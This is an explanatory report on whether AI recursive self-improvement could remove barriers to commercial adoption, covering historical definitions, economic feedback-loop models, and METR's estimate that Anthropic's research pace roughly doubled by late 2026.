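# Recursive self-improvement of AI and whether it could remove the barriers to commercial adoption within years

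## What does the claim say, and what must hold for it to be true?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In the strict sense, people take no part in it. The idea is about sixty years old, but it became a practical matter only in the mid-2020s, when AI companies began using the models they sell for a large share of their own programming.

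Companies train AI models by running a learning algorithm over huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. They divide their computing power, or "compute", between training, experiments that look for better methods, and inference, which means running finished models. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model of a given capability takes less compute to train. If efficiency triples, training takes a third as much. Until recently people did nearly all of this research, and recursive self-improvement (RSI) would mean that the models take it over.

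Many firms today do not use AI for work it could in principle do, because it makes errors that somebody has to catch, it lacks knowledge of the firm, or a regulator will not accept it. According to the claim, if AI speeds up its own development enough, models will soon be so much better that these obstacles disappear within a few years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a bold version of the technical half of the argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The commercial half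 of the argument also requires businesses to adopt the AI, because even expert-level AI produces nothing until it is used.

For the whole projection to come true, five things have to hold:

1. **AI speeds up AI research.** Models take on enough of the work that better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
2. **The speedup sustains itself.** Each better model adds enough to research that progress keeps accelerating, even if human labour and compute stop growing.
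3. **The gains reach ordinary commercial work.** The new models have to be better at accounting, sales or claims handling, and not only at programming and mathematics.
4. **Better AI removes adoption barriers.** An adoption barrier is anything that keeps an organisation from using AI on work where it would otherwise pay.
5. **All this happens within years.** A chain of events that takes three decades would leave the projection wrong even if every link held.

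Moderate doubt about each step adds up. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have come true, should give the whole claim about a one in three chance. But some of the steps could come true without a self-sustaining loop. Ordinary progress could make AI better at office work and lead firms to adopt it widely, though more slowly than with the loop.

### Sixty years of definitions

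In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published the argument that later ones build on. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the key passage. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

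The conclusion does not follow from the premises. If a machine can design a better successor, there will be at least one improvement, but we don't know how large the next one will be or how long it will take. For example, if each generation adds half as much as the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step, even if the improvements never stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In blog posts from late 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he defined it narrowly as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". This definition excluded farming and science because they did not change the human brain.

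Yudkowsky explained the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total received grows linearly, y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to the total so far, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements resembles the second investor. Yudkowsky did not think equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI, but he drew the qualitative lesson that such a process should "either flatline or blow up", because growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. An example of flatlining is a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, which can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50% faster, and then never improve again.

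The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one team improving its own tools in isolation could outpace everyone else. He cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a group that built tools in order to build better tools. The group's ideas were decades ahead, but it never pulled away from the rest of the industry. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. This is still an open objection to any claim that progress inside a laboratory will bring commercial adoption with it.

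An intelligence explosion is also a different thesis from a general economic speedup, as Yudkowsky later stressed. In principle, either could happen without the other. Hanson had modelled a world economy that doubles in size within months because software copies of human brains do the work, with no mind smarter than a person.

The phrase reached a much wider public in June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper reported that Claude models now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and it defined RSI strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic said that it had not reached that point and that RSI was not inevitable. The definition requires the AI to do all the work but sets no pace, so an AI that took five years to build its successor unaided would meet it.

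Others used the phrase more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the same month, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in current systems, which can only be true if partial automation counts as RSI. The article also reports the sceptics' reply that AI agents that write code when engineers ask for it are still far from agents that manage the whole effort.

A group of economists has largely given up on the phrase for this reason. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that on the broadest reading, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, RSI could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They define these terms instead:

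| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to accelerate progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute |
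| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

An AI company's research is automatable if its models can do everything its researchers do at the same cost. The company may not have automated it yet, because regulation or slowness to change can keep people in their jobs. If the company does hand all its research to the models, it can run as many copies as its compute allows, so its research workforce grows enormously and progress speeds up sharply.

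Progress then keeps speeding up only if that growing staff outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. If the difficulty rises fast enough in AI, even a fully automated laboratory will slow down after its initial jump. Good's argument leaves out this case, because he treated the ability to build a better machine as sufficient for an explosion.

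AI progress could also accelerate without full automation. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which help produce better models, while people still work in the laboratory. This economic loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because chips and data centres take time to build.

An explosion requires still more. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, grows according to dA/dt = A^φ. If φ stays fixed at any value above one, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the explosion in the economists' table. No physical process does this, and Cunningham and colleagues think the strength of the loop will likely change as parts of the process run into limits. For instance, if the low-level code that drives the chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. The result would be a growth spurt, an acceleration that later fades.

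*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A large enough spurt could qualify. This meaning is more useful to somebody running a business, because five years of progress in one year would upset most plans even if progress later slowed.

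Economists measure each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory raises only its compute for experiments by 1% and finds improvements 0.4% faster, the elasticity is 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, doubling the compute multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. The strength of a loop with several links is the product of their elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues use these products to derive the threshold above which acceleration sustains itself.

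Even if the acceleration clears the threshold, most businesses might not benefit. The same economists separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms and do similar checkable work, from broad ones, which produce value across the economy. Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow kind. A computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster, but it can't check a marketing strategy that way. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar argument from outside economics, that stronger performance on tasks with automatically verifiable answers does not imply that models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement would need. Narrow gains could still lead to broad ones. An AI built to optimise benchmarks might discover a method of learning from far fewer examples, which would help nearly everywhere.

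### Capability, adoption and diffusion

Invention produces a capability, meaning that a model can do some piece of work when somebody tests it. Adoption is one organisation putting AI to regular use, and diffusion is the spread of such use through an economy. Years can separate these stages, and commercial value depends mostly on adoption and diffusion.

Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, shows a gap opening within weeks between what AI can do and the benefit people get from it. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the project's first weeks, enough to move the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to patching them. The findings could improve security only once people had written and installed the patches.

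Several barriers keep AI from doing work it could do, and some are limitations of the model itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, even Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, rejects as naive the view that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive. Tests of a model usually supply the relevant facts with the question, whereas an employee learns them over months. Better AI could plausibly overcome this inability to learn on the job.

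Other barriers lie within the organisation or outside it. A firm may have no one free to check the output, or the law may require a human signature. Some information also becomes available only with time. Anthropic observes that no amount of intelligence can reveal in advance what a drug does over decades of use.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the arithmetic of whatever remains. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster, the speedup of the whole is

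speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour job ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the whole job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the job only five times faster, because the other 20 hours would remain.

Anthropic has run into this itself. As Claude produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and staff outside engineering came up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company could pursue. Applying the same reasoning to the wider world, Anthropic writes that recursive improvement alone would not suggest an immediate change in industrial production or in how markets function, and that bottlenecks would still limit the pace of change for most people. This is a notable concession from a company that takes RSI so seriously, and it bears directly on the fourth and fifth steps.

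The formula does not settle the matter, because p can rise over time. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing share of research tasks from people, so each software advance would speed up more of the process than the last. An optimist about commercial adoption can make the same argument about an insurance office, where AI might first draft letters, then check them, and eventually answer the regulator's questions. Much of the disagreement over adoption barriers is about how close p can get to one, and how soon.

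Because use lags behind capability, rising business use over the next few years would be weak evidence for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities froze at today's level, since existing models have only begun to spread.

### Who expects what

Leaders of AI companies tend to expect the first step soon, and often the second. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept below the frontier. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Anthropic considers a middle course most likely, in which AI does a substantial part of the development while people still set research directions and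 judge results.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic.

Growth economists are more reserved. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening, and that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering large chip clusters, which will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different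 in nature.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who sees AI as a normal technology, distinguishes between delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and speeding up progress. He argues that none of these amounts to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He expects no sudden change even if AI fully automates the tasks in most cognitive jobs, because people will still do the essential work between those tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

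## How much does AI speed up AI research now?

Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been before October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, made this estimate after studying the company from inside for eleven weeks. The estimate covers only one company and only tasks that have a clear goal and results that a program or another model can grade, and most of the key evidence is secret.

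METR published the estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

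### Twice the earlier rate

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine many benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can compare models from different years even though each test eventually becomes too easy. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares rates of improvement, so it does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable. In the Associated Press report on the assessment, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

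The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

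The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap could arise because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that Anthropic's progress had been comparatively slow before the acceleration and that its newer models may be overfitted to the benchmarks.

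Another possibility was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from that time, suggested that the model might simply be larger, with more training compute than the trend would predict. In that case, later models would fall back to a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased models METR saw do not. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

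Based on the benchmarks and evidence METR could not publish, most of its team estimated that the rate of progress was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, so some acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain. The estimate was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

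### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the true rate was 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or to only about 1.3 times if the true rate was 1.4 times.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgement. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI's help they now try far more.

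AI could plausibly speed up research this way without doing the research itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR about "signs of life". METR measured people working faster with AI, which is well short of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense.

### What Anthropic withheld

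Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose any removals. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

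Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark estimate but have to take the 80% largely on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it faced some pressure. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

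In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

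In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", where capabilities advance, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained pace reached before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the findings as showing that the company had already met it by the autumn.

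### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic had reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But this share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If engineers spend as long specifying and checking code as they once spent typing it, Claude could write all of it without saving them any time.

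The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times the code would imply for research. He treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code C and everything else N, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

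Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If that share was half and AI helps only with coding, C rises eightfold, N stays the same, and research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive for the code to have grown eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved most of their time into coding, and a fivefold gain per hour is enough. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across this range, but falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

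The estimate's weak point is the eightfold increase in lines of code, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate drops to around two. Researchers also now produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central figure, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

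If a company's researchers work 2.8 times faster, its research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule that, with compute held fixed, the research speedup is the labour speedup raised to the power of 0.55, which gives about 1.8. This estimate is close to what METR found four months later using a different method, but it depends heavily on the exponent and on the guess that coding used to take half the time.

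### Why people misjudge their own speedup

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is simpler and produces larger estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated an average speedup of about twelve times from the best internal model. METR treated the Slack results as very loose evidence.

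In a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, such impressions were wrong even about whether AI sped people up or slowed them down. METR gave experienced open-source developers a set of tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. AI made them about 20% slower, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date, because the models and people's experience with them have changed too much since then. Kwa also attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

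METR tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not time tasks properly when developers ran several AI agents at once.

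METR turned to surveys instead. In one published in May 2026, it asked separately about speed and the value of the work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI most on work that matters less. For example, a researcher who makes a chart in five minutes instead of two hours has worked 24 times as fast, but might never have made the chart without AI.

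The same respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The groups and measures differ, so the comparison proves little, but it is a reason to suspect that the newer answers are also too high.

Anthropic expects that the true figure in its March poll was somewhat below four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the same period, explains that the number, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful to the company as having all its technical staff do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely.

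Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Counts of activity have a similar weakness. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence than comparing enthusiasts with everyone else. But even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so an hour of agent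 work is clearly worth less than an hour of a colleague's.

### What the models can do on their own

Tests of the models don't rely on opinion, but they have to be narrow. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Still, within a year the models went from roughly human performance to far beyond it at one clearly defined part of research.

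The models have also carried out a whole research project. In early 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between a model trained under weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

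A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

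The test favours the models by design, since the researcher had always chosen poorly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. So the results show improvement from one model to the next, but they do not show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with. Research judgement may still limit how far automation can go.

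In September, Anthropic began publishing a more direct measure, the share of its AI research that Claude carries out with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Engadget reported the August figure (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

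The rise is steep, but the company itself classifies the work. Researchers gain time when Claude takes over work that people used to do, but the share can also grow because the company adds a lot of new work that only Claude does, which doesn't free up their time.

When AI takes over people's work, checking its output uses up part of the time saved. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, or 30 hours in all, and the agents succeed 46% of the time. They complete about five tasks, which saves roughly 14 hours. But the researcher does not know in advance which five will succeed, so all ten need checking, which takes 5 hours at half an hour each. The work still takes about 21 hours, making the researcher 1.4 times faster. If the success rate rose to 90% and checking took as long as before, the same work would take 8 hours, a speedup of nearly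 four times. Moderate gains in reliability can therefore produce large gains in speed, provided that checking does not get harder.

Outside the companies, METR tracks the time horizon of public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

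The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. The pace has roughly doubled, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. This agreement is encouraging because time horizons do not depend on Anthropic's internal scores. But the two estimates cover different periods, METR has changed its tasks, and both rely mostly on work with checkable answers. If models are improving faster on such work than on other work, both estimates will overstate the pace of progress in the same way.

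### What a doubling of progress means

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and AI has so far sped up only the work on algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast.

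Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, labour has to speed up ninefold (three squared) to make algorithmic progress three times as fast. Under other plausible assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work.

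A tenfold speedup is far above Kwa's 2.5, although his estimate is for the spring and covers only coding. Cotra notes that it lines up with the twelvefold speedup in Anthropic's Slack polls, but emoji votes are weak evidence. Small differences in METR's estimate of how much faster progress has become also lead to much larger differences in the calculated speedup of research labour. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR said would not surprise it, the same arithmetic requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to speed up about 2.6 times, which is almost the same as Kwa's figure.

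A doubled pace could hold steady or be the start of further acceleration. If it holds steady, the next five years will bring as much AI progress as ten would have at the old rate, which would matter a great deal but would not be a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's data covers about a year since the change, too short a time to tell which is happening. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

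A doubling in the pace of progress means a business gets in one year the model it would otherwise have had in two, at least for tasks like those in the benchmarks. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are hard to define and grade. Much office work is like this. An insurer that wants AI to handle its disputed claims cannot tell from AECI whether a model that can do so will arrive any sooner.

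## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In the most detailed public calibration, it has a little over half the strength needed to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips. That estimate depends on one input that is close to a guess, and reasonable changes to another input can push it past the threshold. If AI took over all of the research, the loop would be stronger, and most central estimates for that case are slightly above the threshold.

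### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, the model has research staff (L) and existing algorithmic efficiency (A) determine how fast efficiency improves:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much a larger staff helps. It is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, a fixed staff adds the same amount to efficiency every year. Efficiency then goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and its annual growth slows from 100% to 50% to 33%.

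With a fixed staff, growth could speed up only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one much easier. In most industries, each discovery makes the next one harder. AI has kept up its pace partly because companies kept hiring people and buying chips. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700.

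Cunningham and colleagues extend the model by making AI capability an input to research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the more capable model then helps to find better algorithms. This loop sustains an acceleration if

r × e × c > 1

- **r** is the returns to research effort: how many times efficiency doubles when research effort, counting people, AI and experiments, doubles once.
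- **e** is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If one point brings 10% more research, e is about 0.1.
- **c** converts efficiency into ECI points. If c is 6.5, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

Above 1, each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round requires. Below 1, it adds less, so progress slows once companies stop adding people and chips.

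### A loop at about half strength

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have research staff and computing power. They take c = 6.5 from how ECI scores have risen with training compute. The condition becomes 1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e has to exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

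They estimate the real e from the poll in which Anthropic's researchers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives e = ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56.

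To see what 0.56 means, suppose efficiency triples. Models gain about 7 ECI points, which raises research effort 1.9 times. But ideas have also become harder to find, so with r at 1, research effort has to triple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. It has less than doubled, so growth slows.

The value of c has the most support of the three, though it assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. There is evidence that recent algorithms help large models more than small ones, so the two effects could differ. The value of r is one rough growth rate divided by another. There is almost no evidence for the value of e, and the economists think the fourfold gain is very likely too high.

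Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the result is:

| Assumption | r | e | r × e × 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 1 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| AI makes research 1.8 times as productive, not 4 times | 1 | 0.037 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold | 2.1 | 0.087 | 1.18 |

The 1.8 figure is Thomas Kwa's estimate for research as a whole, after allowing for fixed compute. The tenfold rise is from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers the whole development process, not only the initial training. If Ho's estimate and the other inputs are right, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

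Another way to estimate e is from spending. One more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old model, though the studies behind this range are old. Multiplying that percentage by the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI gives e, but no company publishes that share. For e to reach the threshold, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30%, and practically all of it if the figure is 15%.

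But the share is clearly growing, which is a good reason to think that e is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. This increase also counts as research effort, so r will fall unless algorithms improve faster.

The value of 0.09 is also an average over 16 points, and early models helped research much less than recent ones. Suppose AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 10 points and 4 times as productive after all 16. Over the last 6 points, e would be about 0.16, just above the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they show that the average could be below the threshold even if the loop has recently become strong enough to sustain itself.

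### If AI did all the research

In the calibration, making AI 1% more efficient raises research effort by only 0.56%, because research still depends on people and experiments. Full automation could raise that figure to 1%, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers if each needs half as much compute. The condition for the feedback loop to sustain itself would then simplify to r > 1.

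There would be millions of AI researchers from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that one researcher's daily work takes about half a million. That makes 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert costs no more to run than current models.

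The value of r determines whether the workforce then grows fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research by comparing past gains in efficiency with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. Together they span 0.4 to 3.2, and only one lies entirely above 1.

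From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could speed up:

1. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With fully automated research, the growth rate of efficiency rises in proportion to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
3. A tenfold growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings.
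4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months.

At the end of that time, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

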